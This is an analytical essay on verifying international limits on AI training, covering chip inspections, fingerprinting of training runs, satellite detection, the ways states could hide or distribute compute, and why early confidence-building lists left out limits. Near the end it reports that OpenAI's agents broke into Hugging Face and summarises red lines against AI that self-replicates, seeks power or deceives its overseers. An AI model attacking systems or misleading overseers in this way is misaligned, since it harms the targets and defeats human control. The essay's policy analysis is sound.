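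Physical inspection is the simplest way to begin. Inspectors visit a data center, count the chips, compare the serial numbers with the declaration and install cameras to show that no chips leave. Scher and Thiergart think this could start immediately if governments allowed access. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, point to a good precedent in arms control, the New START treaty, which allowed the United States and Russia to each carry out 18 inspections a year. These included counting warheads on deployed missiles. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspections as deployable now, but notes that they take a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

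Counting chips doesn't reveal what they have computed. Shavit's design for finding out works as follows.

1. At random moments, software built into each chip saves a copy of part of the model in the chip's memory, and records a fingerprint of that copy.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of the training run, which includes the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. An inspector picks chips at random, checks that nobody has tampered with them and reads the fingerprints.
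4. For each fingerprint, the developer must produce a transcript that would lead to exactly that copy of the model.
5. The two sides recompute samples of the transcript to see whether it is authentic, since repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original.

A real transcript shows how large the training run was and what data the developer used. If the developer has no transcript for a fingerprint, the gap counts against the developer, as missing accounts would in a financial audit.

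Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a country owns 100,000 chips and secretly runs 4,000 of them at full speed for a year, which is enough for slightly more than 10^26 FLOP. Each random inspection has a 4 percent chance of picking one of these chips, so the chance that *n* inspections all miss is 0.96^*n*. That chance falls below 10 percent after 57 inspections. Shavit also allows for chips that have not yet saved a copy and arrives at about 60 inspections a year. At a more realistic 35 percent utilization, the country would need about 11,500 chips, and 19 inspections would be enough to do the same.

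Detecting smaller training runs takes far more inspections. To catch a run of 10^25 FLOP anywhere among ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to sample about 232,000 chips a year. Shavit assumes that one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, so this would take 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had about 280 in 2021. These estimates depend on inspectors having a complete list of chips to sample from.

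Shavit acknowledges gaps in the design. Many chips already sold lack the necessary security features. Companies also use the same chips for other work, such as climate modeling, and there is no simple way to tell from a chip whether it is training a model. Someone with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's built-in protections, so the inspector has to look for damage. Recomputing samples also requires a computing center that both sides trust not to leak the developer's data, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

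Engineers could instead attach devices from outside. A network tap would copy the traffic between chips for confidential analysis, and power meters could show whether the declared work accounts for the electricity used. Baker and colleagues favor such devices for existing hardware because technicians could add some of them to chips that lack security features. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes placing the tap on the link between a data center and the outside world. The tap would provide raw evidence of how a site uses its chips, but someone else would still have to judge whether that use was allowed.

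Scher and Thiergart particularly like a cruder method, restricting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast internal links but a very slow link to everything else. It could still answer users' questions, because text takes little bandwidth, but it could not efficiently join thousands of other chips in a training run. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only small changes to existing technology, plus physical access and monitoring, and inspectors would not have to read any of the company's code.

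### Finding the chips that it does not declare

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-speed memory, and the Dutch company ASML alone builds the machines that print the finest circuits. With so few suppliers, a registry could track each new chip from the factory to a data center. Even without a registry, Epoch AI used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but it located the buildings for only 15 percent of the total.

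Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace much of the remainder too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. If each performs 10^15 operations a second, they are enough for 27 simultaneous 90-day training runs of 10^26 operations each. The chips probably belong to many owners with ordinary business reasons for having them, but nobody can prove this from public records.

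Large sites are hard to hide. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts and need cooling towers or big water-cooled machinery, which looks odd on a building of only 2,000 square meters. Joshua Clymer tested an automatic classifier on satellite images. It found every data center above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed every one below. A thousand chips need only the kind of rooftop cooling equipment that hospitals and supermarkets have, and a hundred fit in a shipping container. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, is somewhat more hopeful. It rates sites of 10,000 chips as probably easy to find, sites of 1,000 as uncertain, and sites below 100 as difficult.

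A 90-day run at the 10^26 FLOP threshold takes about 37 megawatts, so satellites should find the site. A 90-day run at the 10^25 FLOP threshold takes under 4 megawatts, which is below the level at which Clymer's classifier worked. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the 10-megawatt line is based on one open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. A state could also hide a larger site, and Wasil and colleagues mention underground construction and cooling systems that release heat into a lake or the sea.

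Electricity records are of limited help, because bitcoin mines, smelters and paper mills also draw a steady load around the clock. Customs and banking records can show large purchases of chips, but chips made and used in the same country don't appear in customs records.

The remaining source of information is people, since building and running a secret data center takes staff, and some of them may talk. Wasil and colleagues cite the US program that rewards those who report financial fraud. Three insiders exposed the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch, which led to a $415 million settlement in 2016 and $83 million in awards. An engineer in a closed state project has no such protection and may not be able to contact a foreign inspector. Regular interviews could give staff a chance to talk, if the host government allows the interviews and doesn't punish people afterwards.

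### What is ready now

The table below combines the judgments of Wasil and colleagues, Scher and Thiergart, and Baker and colleagues, and uses the 2026 work where it is more recent.

| Method | What it can show | Readiness | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections of declared sites | Whether the declared chips are there | Possible now, with access | Hosts may hide chips or doctor records |
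| Satellite images | Sites above roughly 10 megawatts | In use | Small or concealed sites |
| Customs and financial records | Large purchases of chips | In use for other goods | Domestic production, shell companies |
| Chip registry | Who owns new chips | Partial: private researchers trace most owners | Older chips, smuggling |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any kind of violation | Possible now | Loyalty, fear, small teams |
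| Limits on links between chips | That a site cannot join a large run | Near: small changes to existing equipment | Needs constant monitoring |
| Network taps and power sensors | Whether records match activity | Needs development | Forged or disguised workloads |
| On-chip logs and location reports | What a chip did, and roughly where | Needs development, often new chips | Tampering by a capable state |
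| Recomputing samples of a run | Whether a training record is genuine | Needs a center that both sides trust | Cleverly faked records |

Most of the verification methods available now involve observing buildings and people, while methods that could show what a chip has computed still need work. Scher and Thiergart wrote that most of the approaches they reviewed would take years of research, and Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical methods until engineers make substantial progress. To compensate, the RAND group proposes six largely independent layers, three technical and three that rely on staff or intelligence, so that a cheater would have to defeat them all. The staff-based layers could provide some assurance with little preparation.

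The most demanding audits may be some way off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a four-level scale for AI audits whose top level combines surprise inspections, destructive testing of sample hardware and continuous monitoring for deception. A state that suspects a capable rival of deliberate fraud would want this level of audit, but the researchers who devised the scale call it "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

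Governments could use export controls to practice verification methods that they could later use to monitor an AI agreement. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) covers checks on buyers of American chips, including video inspections of data centers and random requests to return particular chips at short notice, which a buyer could not meet if it had secretly resold them. A treaty with Beijing would differ politically, because Washington would have to accept similar checks on its own data centers instead of only imposing them on customers.

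### Four weak points

Better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed to train an equally good model. Rahman uses an estimate of a threefold efficiency gain each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today will need about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. That run would take about 4,100 chips and 4 megawatts, which is below the size that satellites reliably detect. Negotiators could lower the cap every year to keep up, but each reduction would make detection harder. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the part of verification most likely to fail as thresholds drop, while a registry and the monitoring of known sites hold up better.

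Slower research would ease the problem. In the strict treaty that Rahman assumes, software improves 1.5-fold each year instead of threefold, so the gain over two years is about 2.3-fold instead of ninefold. Slowing research this much would require limits on research as well as training, and monitoring what researchers investigate is much more intrusive than counting chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how states might check limits on research.

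**Compute spent after pre-training.** Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then improve the model further, for example by rewarding it for correct answers, and they can also let it compute for longer on each question. A cap that counts only pre-training does not cover either of these, or a developer who spends compute only on improving a published model. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues therefore includes a separate, lower cap of 10^23 FLOP for later training. Computing at the time of use is harder to limit, because inspectors would have to know about every copy of the model in operation. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep a model's files inside one data center and monitoring that center closely. This might work for a closed model, but not for one that anybody can download.

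Developers prefer to train in one place because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but newer methods reduce this exchange so much that ordinary internet connections might be enough. Rahman estimates that a determined developer could pass 10^24 FLOP with $1.6 million worth of chips spread over sites too small for any proposed registry, 10^25 with $31 million and 10^26 with $3.8 billion. These estimates are extrapolations that allow up to two years, and the largest published run of this kind that Rahman cites used about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. Even so, they suggest that a treaty with a low cap could be hard to enforce, since $31 million is a modest sum for a state.

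Training a model across scattered sites wastes computing power, so a cheater needs more chips, and a registry covering most of the world's chips would make them harder to obtain. At 10^25 FLOP, scattered training costs about three times as much as training in one place. Rahman recommends registering small clusters by memory as well as speed, because a large model needs a lot of memory wherever it is trained. He thinks watching internet traffic would achieve little because the traffic is encrypted and easy to disguise. Whistleblowers and ordinary police work should do better, and they have more chances the longer an operation runs.

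Inspection can expose the secrets a state most wants to protect. Gan cites Coe and Vaynman's argument that arms control is rare because the openness that would reassure a rival can also make a country less secure. In AI, the secrets include the finished model, which a thief can copy in full. Baker and colleagues add that verification could slow innovation and concentrate power in whoever runs it, and they would limit it to the largest users of compute.

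*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which led the work, says an ideal scheme would prove compliance while protecting both sides' most important secrets. Some of the methods described above come close. Inspectors can compare fingerprints without seeing the model, a secure processor can run an agreed test without showing either side the other's files, and Shavit would let a country ship selected chips, with their storage removed, to a neutral site so that foreigners never enter its data centers. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is optimistic that new tools of this type will make agreements credible without forcing states or companies to reveal their secrets.

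These protections are strongest when the question is simple, such as how many chips are in a building, because inspectors need to see very little to answer it. To find out whether a model can design a pathogen, inspectors have to run it on hardware that both governments trust, using a test that one government may not want to show the other.

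## Why the early lists left out limits and verification

Many of these inspection tools were unfinished when the early catalogs came out, but people were already proposing limits on AI development and ways to enforce them. Some of those people also worked on the catalogs, so ignorance of these ideas does not explain their absence.

### Proposals outside the catalogs

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated March 22, 2023, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter had 27,565 signatures by May 5. Such a pause is a limit on development, although the letter addressed companies rather than governments.

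Two months later, OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed something closer to an international agreement in a blog post, *Governance of superintelligence*. They wrote that the world would probably one day need an authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for projects to build AI more intelligent than people. The authority could inspect and audit any project above a certain level of capability or compute. They thought tracking compute and energy use might make this workable, and raised the possibility of limiting how fast the most advanced AI could improve each year. The post touched on compute monitoring, verification and a limit on development, none of which any catalog had proposed.

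People who worked on the catalogs also contributed to two academic proposals in 2023. Robert Trager, a co-author of the 2023 workshop proceedings, was lead author of a plan for an international organization that would certify countries, rather than companies, as meeting agreed standards for civilian AI. Member states would refuse imports made with AI from uncertified countries. Trager and Miles Brundage of OpenAI, another co-author of the proceedings, contributed to a paper by Lewis Ho and colleagues on international institutions for advanced AI. One institution they considered would set safety standards and possibly monitor compliance. Shavit's design for checking training runs dates from March of the same year.

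The workshop may have met before some of this appeared. Shoker and colleagues say their participants' support for joint red-teaming coincidentally matched a White House announcement of May 2023, which suggests that the participants had met by then. But the writers were still consulting web pages on July 28. Their bibliography includes a Chinese newspaper's report that OpenAI's chief executive had called for global cooperation on AI regulation, but not the open letter, the OpenAI post or Shavit's design. Two of the workshop's groups had raised an "IAEA for AI" on their own, so the writers did not need these sources to think of inspections.

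### Confidence-building as a cheap first step

One explanation is that CBMs are supposed to be inexpensive and voluntary, unlike limits and inspections. Shoker and colleagues favor CBMs for foundation models because they involve fewer parties than a treaty, so they take less time and money to negotiate. A government that would not stake its credibility on a formal treaty might accept a voluntary measure. A cap on training verified by foreign inspectors would lose most of these advantages.

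Horowitz and Scharre raised a similar concern in 2021 about a code of conduct for military AI. If a country cut its investment because it believed its rivals were following the code, it would be exposed if they cheated. They thought democracies would be especially exposed, because their bureaucracies tend to ensure compliance with what they sign. They expected this risk to push governments toward an informal code that would not require them to limit their capabilities. They also saw an advantage in shared testing standards, which require no commitment to limit capabilities.

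However, the UN's types of CBM include constraint and verification, and the 1986 Stockholm rules had both. Voluntary measures can also create obligations. Puscas reports from a workshop of UNIDIR specialists that states have reacted sternly when another state abruptly dropped a long-standing voluntary practice, such as reporting on its nuclear activities. The early authors therefore had room for stricter measures but preferred to start with easier ones. UNODA describes a similar sequence, in which military CBMs first correct misperceptions and over time make arms limits easier to agree on.

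Some supporters of limits also had a reason to keep them out of CBMs. In the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons, several states have stressed that CBMs must not replace a binding treaty. Puscas cites papers by the Non-Aligned Movement in 2022 and by Pakistan in March 2023. Other states, such as Russia and Türkiye, treat CBMs as a goal in their own right. The United Kingdom argued that a treaty could not serve the purpose of CBMs, though it accepted that states could have both. A government that wants to ban a weapon could reasonably fear that listing the ban as a voluntary measure would lead to a promise instead of a law. These positions concern weapons, not frontier models, but the three OpenAI founders also placed the inspections they proposed under a new authority and did not describe them as confidence-building.

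### No limits without assurance about rivals

Another explanation is that states are reluctant to limit themselves without guarantees about their rivals. Shoker and colleagues give the example of France's Defence Ethics Committee, which in 2021 advised continuing research into autonomous weapons, partly so that France could counter an enemy that developed them.

A simple calculation shows when a government would accept a limit. Let *G* be what a country gains if both sides keep the limit, *L* what it loses if only it does, and *c* the chance that the rival cheats. The limit is worth accepting if

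(1 − *c*) × *G* > *c* × *L*.

If the loss from being cheated is four times the gain from the agreement, the country should accept only if it thinks the chance of cheating is below 20 percent. Suppose inspectors catch a cheater with probability *d*, early enough to prevent the loss. The right-hand side becomes *c* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. Even if the chance of cheating is 50 percent, the country should now accept the limit as long as *d* is above 75 percent. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how a country could reject a limit without inspections and accept the same limit with them.

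The calculation also explains why the military catalogs could include some limits. A country that would keep humans in control of nuclear launch anyway loses little if a rival does not, so *L* is close to zero. Horowitz and Scharre argue that the United States might adopt such a limit for its own reasons, without first verifying what others do. But a country that alone obeyed a cap on training runs could fall behind in a technology with many military and commercial uses.

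However, this argument supports verification, which would supply the missing guarantee. It explains why an author would not propose a cap without verification, but not why an author would leave out inspections.

In their conclusion, Shoker and colleagues write that some countries may believe CBMs will put them at a disadvantage, and that this belief may make intrusive monitoring "politically intractable in the near-term". They concede that the suggested reward for accepting monitoring, access to shared data, may not be enough for data-rich countries like the United States and China, the two whose participation would matter most.

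Still, a catalog can include measures that governments are likely to refuse. Shoker and colleagues acknowledge that some of their measures are less feasible than others, and they included hotlines although the Chinese military had just refused to answer one. If political difficulty were enough to exclude a measure, they might have left out hotlines too.

### Whether anyone could check

Both main catalogs express doubt that outsiders could monitor AI. Horowitz and Scharre call hidden code a major hurdle for verifying arms control. Shoker and colleagues write that efforts to detect misuse have focused on hardware because software spreads easily and evades monitoring. They add that hardware controls will probably not be enough either, because algorithms improve, users can adapt existing models, and many capable models are available online or free to download. Denying a state new chips also doesn't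 limit how it uses the technology it already has.

These doubts are reasonable, but they mostly concern preventing misuse. Chip controls cannot stop a propagandist who downloads a finished model. However, inspectors checking a cap on large training runs only need to find out whether somebody is using thousands of chips in a forbidden way, which doesn't depend on what people do with downloaded models. Shoker and colleagues do not discuss this narrower task. OpenAI's founders did, and thought that tracking compute gave some hope of making their proposed authority work.

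The tools for a full check were immature in 2023, and most still were three years later, but inspectors could already have visited declared data centers and counted chips if governments had let them in. The catalogs also include measures that were hard or impossible to check. Horowitz and Scharre list common testing standards while conceding that nobody could enforce or verify them, and Shoker and colleagues list system cards while conceding that outsiders struggle to confirm the results. A compute declaration based on trust would have been no weaker than either.

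The workshop's participants could also have listed verification as something to study. They recommended research on how policymakers perceive the risks of foundation models, and two years earlier the NSCAI had recommended work on verifying arms control. Technical immaturity may explain why nobody proposed a working inspection system, but not why the 2023 proceedings contain no proposal to develop one.

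### The laboratories' part in the 2023 list

OpenAI's geopolitics team co-hosted the workshop, and nearly half of the named authors worked at AI companies. A cap on training would have burdened these companies, so a suspicious reader may think they kept it off the list.

The list's contents are consistent with this, since on the whole its measures extended things laboratories already did. Laboratories were already publishing system cards and some evaluations, and several had promised to join public red-teaming and mark AI-made media. Shoker and colleagues acknowledge that some of the measures were already under development as consumer protections.

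The main evidence against the suspicion is that OpenAI's leaders were publicly asking for stricter rules. According to Quartz, shortly before the May post Altman had asked Congress for safety standards, audits, and a new agency to license the development of large models. A company that wanted to avoid the subject of limits would be unlikely to have raised it with Congress. The evidence is limited, though, because the founders wrote that the world would "eventually" need an international authority. A rule for future superintelligence places little burden on a company today, whereas a notice of its next training run would reveal information immediately.

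The other lists also weaken the suspicion, since some left out limits and verification without laboratory influence. No AI laboratory hosted the CNAS report or UNIDIR's 2022 paper, and neither proposes a limit on development or a check between states. A former Google chief chaired the NSCAI, but the commission advised a government and was willing to recommend limits on nuclear use.

The workshop record does not show why limits and verification were left out. Some participants chose to remain anonymous, and the proceedings contain no minutes or list of rejected proposals. The reference to an "IAEA for AI" shows only that participants raised the subject. Critics of the idea may have come from companies, universities or government, and may simply have thought the analogy was poor.

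### Misunderstanding or the technology itself

The early authors mainly wanted to prevent unintended wars. Shoker and colleagues name two communication problems, uncertainty about whether content is authentic and uncertainty about who authorized a decision. Measures that provide information, such as hotlines, suit these problems because they can clear up misunderstandings, which a training cap can't do. The signatories of the open letter and OpenAI's founders were more worried about what the systems themselves might do. That worry is a reason to slow development and inspect the most advanced projects.

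This difference explains much of the contrast between the catalogs and the other proposals of 2023, but not all of it. Horowitz and Scharre also describe a danger that would remain even if all sides understood each other perfectly. AI could speed up combat until humans could no longer control it, a prospect that some Chinese scholars call a battlefield "singularity" and some Americans call "hyperwar". Leaders might have trouble ending a war between machines that act faster than people can respond. Each military might prefer to keep humans in charge but hand control to machines because its rivals had done so. Of the thirteen measures in their catalog, only the nuclear pledges and the off-limits areas would do much about this.

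Shoker and colleagues also worry about the spread of weapons, and report that red-teaming had shown language models might help non-state groups acquire unconventional weapons. Better communication between governments does not address this risk. Shoker and colleagues propose sharing data on refusals, which leaves laboratories free to build more capable models as long as the models refuse dangerous requests.

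Another possible reason is that AI models were still weak. In January 2021, Horowitz and Scharre expected military use of AI to be limited and incremental in the near term. They compared AI to computers or the internal combustion engine, which have so many uses that limiting the technology as a whole makes little sense. They also noted that early attempts to regulate air-delivered weapons and poison gas sometimes foresaw the danger correctly but often produced rules that did not suit the weapons as they developed. By this reasoning, detailed limits on AI would have been premature in 2021.

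The argument is much weaker for August 2023. Shoker and colleagues call the risks of foundation models "currently nascent or empirically unconfirmed", but they also describe rapid improvement in the models and a general view among researchers that safety work was not keeping up. The signatories of the open letter had called for a pause five months earlier. A limit on future training is also meant to take effect before dangerous models exist.

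### UNIDIR's list, workshop and survey of 2024

UNIDIR's 2024 study is a useful test of these explanations. By then the ideas had been public for more than a year, models had improved, and the institute was addressing states rather than laboratories, although Microsoft and nine governments funded its AI program. Puscas also treated constraint as one of the main types of CBM.

The study followed an earlier mapping of AI's risks, which separated risks in the technology itself, such as safety faults, weak cybersecurity and poor interaction between people and machines, from risks to global security, such as miscalculation, escalation and the spread of weapons. Puscas then drew up ten suggested measures as "food for thought", without claiming that UNIDIR endorsed them. Six of the ten offered two ways to proceed, making sixteen options in all.

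In late May 2024, UNIDIR discussed the list behind closed doors with delegates from selected states in all of the UN's regional groups. The delegates scored each option twice from 1 (none) to 4 (high), once for how politically acceptable and feasible it was and once for how much good it would do. The table gives the average scores.

| Measure | Option | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI strategies | Commit publicly to writing one | 3.7 | 3.3 |
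| | Share advice on writing them | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Common safety definitions and standards | Exchanges between national experts | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| | New international mechanism | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons | Publish the general method | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| | Fund training for reviewers | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Talks between militaries | Discuss scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| | Discuss uses other than weapons | 3.3 | 3.4 |
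| Civilian research on safety and cybersecurity | Each state supports its own | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| | Unofficial exchanges between experts | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Measures for particular uses or domains | Agree on unacceptable risks and principles | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Autonomous weapons | Code of conduct | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Testing and evaluation | Publish good practice and lessons | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Non-proliferation and misuse | Strengthen domestic controls | 3.3 | 3.3 |
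| | Convene experts, raise awareness | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| New UN expert group on CBMs for AI | Create it | 2.5 | 2.7 |

The measure for particular uses comes closest to a limit. Governments could agree, for example in a joint declaration, to refrain from using AI in certain contexts or to set strict boundaries on its use. The code of conduct for autonomous weapons could also include red lines. No option involves reporting compute, verifying another state's conduct or limiting AI development.

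The option on particular uses ranked first for impact but only eleventh for acceptability. Puscas thinks the political commitment it implies may have put some delegates off. Talks between militaries, which dealt with similar dangers without requiring a commitment, scored well on both. This fits the explanation that states hesitate to bind themselves. But the option's acceptability score of 3.2 was still above "moderate", so the delegates as a group did not reject limits on use.

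A national strategy was the most acceptable measure, probably because a government can write one alone without giving up much politically. The proposed UN expert group came last on both counts. Puscas suggests that some states feared duplicating other talks and that small delegations lacked the staff to attend more of them. One participant warned against "the proliferation of non-proliferation discussions". She also suggests that some states gave the code of conduct a middling score because they wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons instead, which fits their earlier positions in the UN talks.

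Some delegates in the discussion also feared that talk of CBMs would overstate AI's risks and neglect its benefits, which they thought might include economic development and better protection of civilians in war. Several wanted help to close the gap between countries that build advanced AI and those that do not. A cap on development could freeze that gap, so it is doubtful that they would support one. One argument for a worldwide process, however, was that malicious actors could otherwise move to countries without constraints. Delegates also mentioned incident reporting and a way to signal that an AI system was behaving unexpectedly, but nobody is recorded as proposing inspections.

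Puscas does not say how many people answered the survey. She describes the results as illustrative and cautions that a larger group might have answered differently. Suppose twenty delegates answered and individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.7 points. Each average would then have a standard error of about 0.16, and the difference between two independent averages would have a standard error of about 0.22. The gap of 0.4 between acceptability and impact for particular uses is less than twice that, so chance could plausibly explain it. The standard error may be smaller, though, because the same delegates gave both scores. The gap of 1.2 between the most and least acceptable options would be too large to be due to chance.

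The survey has some problems that more respondents would not solve. UNIDIR chose the states, and a delegate's score does not commit a government. All sixteen options scored between 2.5 and 3.7, which may reflect politeness or the mildness of the list as much as real support. Most importantly, nobody asked the delegates about verification or a limit on development, so the survey provides no direct evidence that states would refuse either, though it shows that they preferred exchanges to new institutions.

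### Which explanations the evidence supports

An explanation that works for all the lists is more convincing than one that works for a single list. The table compares the explanations with the three groups of documents.

| Explanation | Military lists, 2021–2022 | Workshop, 2023 | UNIDIR, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMs should be cheap, and limits belong in treaties | Partly: limits on nuclear use appear | Fits | Partly: limits on use appear |
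| No limits without assurance about rivals | Fits: most limits cost little | The authors say so | Fits weakly, from the survey |
| Nobody could check | The authors say so about software | The authors say so, mainly about misuse | Hardly raised |
| Laboratories kept limits out | Little sign | Possible, unproven | Little sign |
| The main fear was misperception | The authors say so | The authors say so | Partly: the list also covers misuse |
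| Models were weaker | Plausible | Weak | Weak |

The focus on misperception is the best-supported explanation for the lists up to 2023, since it appears in the papers' statements of purpose and predicts most of the measures they proposed. The preference for easy first steps and the reluctance of states to limit themselves are also well supported. The two work together, because an author looking for measures that rivals might adopt soon would naturally begin with undemanding ones. These three explanations are probably enough to account for the absence of limits on development.

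These explanations are less convincing for verification than for limits. Doubts about checking were sincere and partly right, but the same authors still listed other measures that nobody could check. The best explanation on record is fear of intrusive monitoring, which Shoker and colleagues say only "may" be true. They explain why states might resist limits and inspections, but they never give any of these points as their reason for leaving something out. Linking these points to the contents of their list is therefore an inference, though a fairly safe one.

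The laboratories' influence is still conjecture. Drafts of the proceedings or notes from the workshop's small groups could show whether anyone proposed a training limit and who objected.

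## What the lists from 2024 to 2026 added

In October 2023, two months after the OpenAI–Berkeley proceedings came out, computer scientists from China, North America and Europe asked governments for some of the measures the proceedings lacked. They met near Oxford for the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and recommended red lines, which are things that no AI system may do or be able to do. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, from CHAI, a research center at Berkeley, gives the terms. Operators would have to immediately shut down any system that crossed a line, including every copy. Developers of the most advanced models would have to satisfy regulators, during training as well as before release, that their systems would not cross one.

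The group has since met in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*. Its statements address the same governments about many of the same dangers, but they are not catalogs in the sense used so far, because the scientists do not present their measures as confidence-building.

### Red lines and how to enforce them

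At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, the scientists agreed on five red lines, which appear in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). No AI system should:

- have the ability to replicate or upgrade itself unless people expressly approve and take part;
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence;
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions;
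- be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross any of the other lines.

These are limits on development, since three of the five forbid an ability that a developer would have to avoid building. They ban named capabilities but would not cap or pause training. Under the line on self-improvement, a company could still use AI to build a better AI as long as people approved and took part, so the line would not slow a race between companies whose managers approved every step.

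The wording would also need to be more precise before a treaty could use it. OpenAI's agents attacked a real company when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but whether they crossed the fourth line depends on how much damage counts as "serious".

For enforcement, the scientists proposed that each government register AI models and training runs above a threshold of compute or capability. National regulators would adopt common requirements, and an international audit would check whether each country's rules met the standard. Countries that failed would lose access to global markets. This resembles the 2023 plan for certifying countries, led by Robert Trager, who also signed the Beijing statement. The audit would examine a country's rules, so a state with good laws could pass it while running a secret project.

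IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, issued in Venice in September 2024, gives more procedural detail. It proposes that scrutiny increase with a model's abilities. A model below certain early-warning thresholds would need only limited testing. Above them, the developer would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument that would convince scientists that the design is safe. Independent auditors would check the developer's claims, and states could require outside experts to approve the safety case before the developer trained the model further. Monitoring would continue after release.

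The Venice signatories also wanted national safety authorities to agree on model registration, incident reporting, contingency plans and "tripwires" (events that would trigger a response). An international body would bring these authorities together and could later set verification standards, with market access as the reward for compliance.

Their third proposal was for many governments and philanthropists to pay into new funds for verification research, so that no single country would control the results. The methods would first let states check a developer's test results without exposing its secrets, and might later let states check one another's declarations of large training runs. The 2023 workshop proceedings included no proposal for such research.

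Scientists at the July 2025 IDAIS meeting in Shanghai discussed AI systems that deceive the people in charge of them. According to the organizers' summary in *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, they called for mandatory safety evaluations, red-teaming and monitoring, and for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" on actions that AI must never take. An international body would coordinate standards and verification. Forbidden actions are easier to observe than forbidden abilities, but the harm may already have happened by the time anyone observes them.

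These statements express the views of individuals, including people from Zhipu AI, ByteDance and Anthropic, and no government signed them. After the Beijing meeting, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organizers. The organizers had an incentive to report a warm reception, and expressing enthusiasm did not commit the officials to anything.

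The Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025) asks governments for an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines", citing dangers ranging from engineered pandemics to mass unemployment. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) reports on a 2025 workshop in Athens that sorted possible red lines into seven areas. One area, autonomous weapons and military escalation, would fit in any confidence-building list. Others, such as children's safety and human rights, have little to do with accidental war. The participants did not fully agree on the specific lines, and the report includes ideas that "gathered notable support".

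The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain stayed closer to the older military lists. Its 2025 report, *Responsible by Design*, proposed legally binding limits on AI in nuclear command and control. Horowitz and Scharre had suggested a similar but less legally strict limit in 2021 as a confidence-building measure.

### Confidence-building proposals of the same years

Specialists in security and diplomacy also continued to propose confidence-building measures. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) applies the approach to uncrewed military systems in the Indo-Pacific, where armed forces have little experience of operating them near one another. In 2025, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues compared more than 40 American and Chinese policy and company documents to find promising topics for dialogue. Both countries' documents raised concerns about unreliable systems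 and a lack of transparency, which are easier subjects for a first meeting than limits on what either country may do.

Most of the 2026 proposals concern the US–China talks. MacCarthy and Schonander, in *How the US and China Can Cooperate to Reduce Urgent AI Risks*, recommend that experts exchange methods of testing, red-teaming and reducing risk, without binding commitments. They would keep export controls and access to American models out of the discussion. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, want a standing forum that draws on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two armed forces discuss safety at sea. They think US–China dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some practical value.

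Bill Bishop's *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, written with OpenAI's model Astra, suggests quarterly meetings in a neutral country. The agenda includes nuclear command, biological risks, frontier model safety and incident notification. Bishop describes the aim as reducing risk and leaves comprehensive AI governance aside. A similarly cautious paper on the website of CISS, Tsinghua University's security-studies center, recommends starting with misuse by criminals and terrorists and suggests confidence-building measures to reduce cyber incidents involving AI.

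Two participants in a long-running dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua went a little further. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Melanie Sisson argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or other strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed red lines against AI deciding to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems on its own. He also proposed protecting energy, finance and health care, and creating a military hotline for AI incidents. Neither government has publicly endorsed these proposals.

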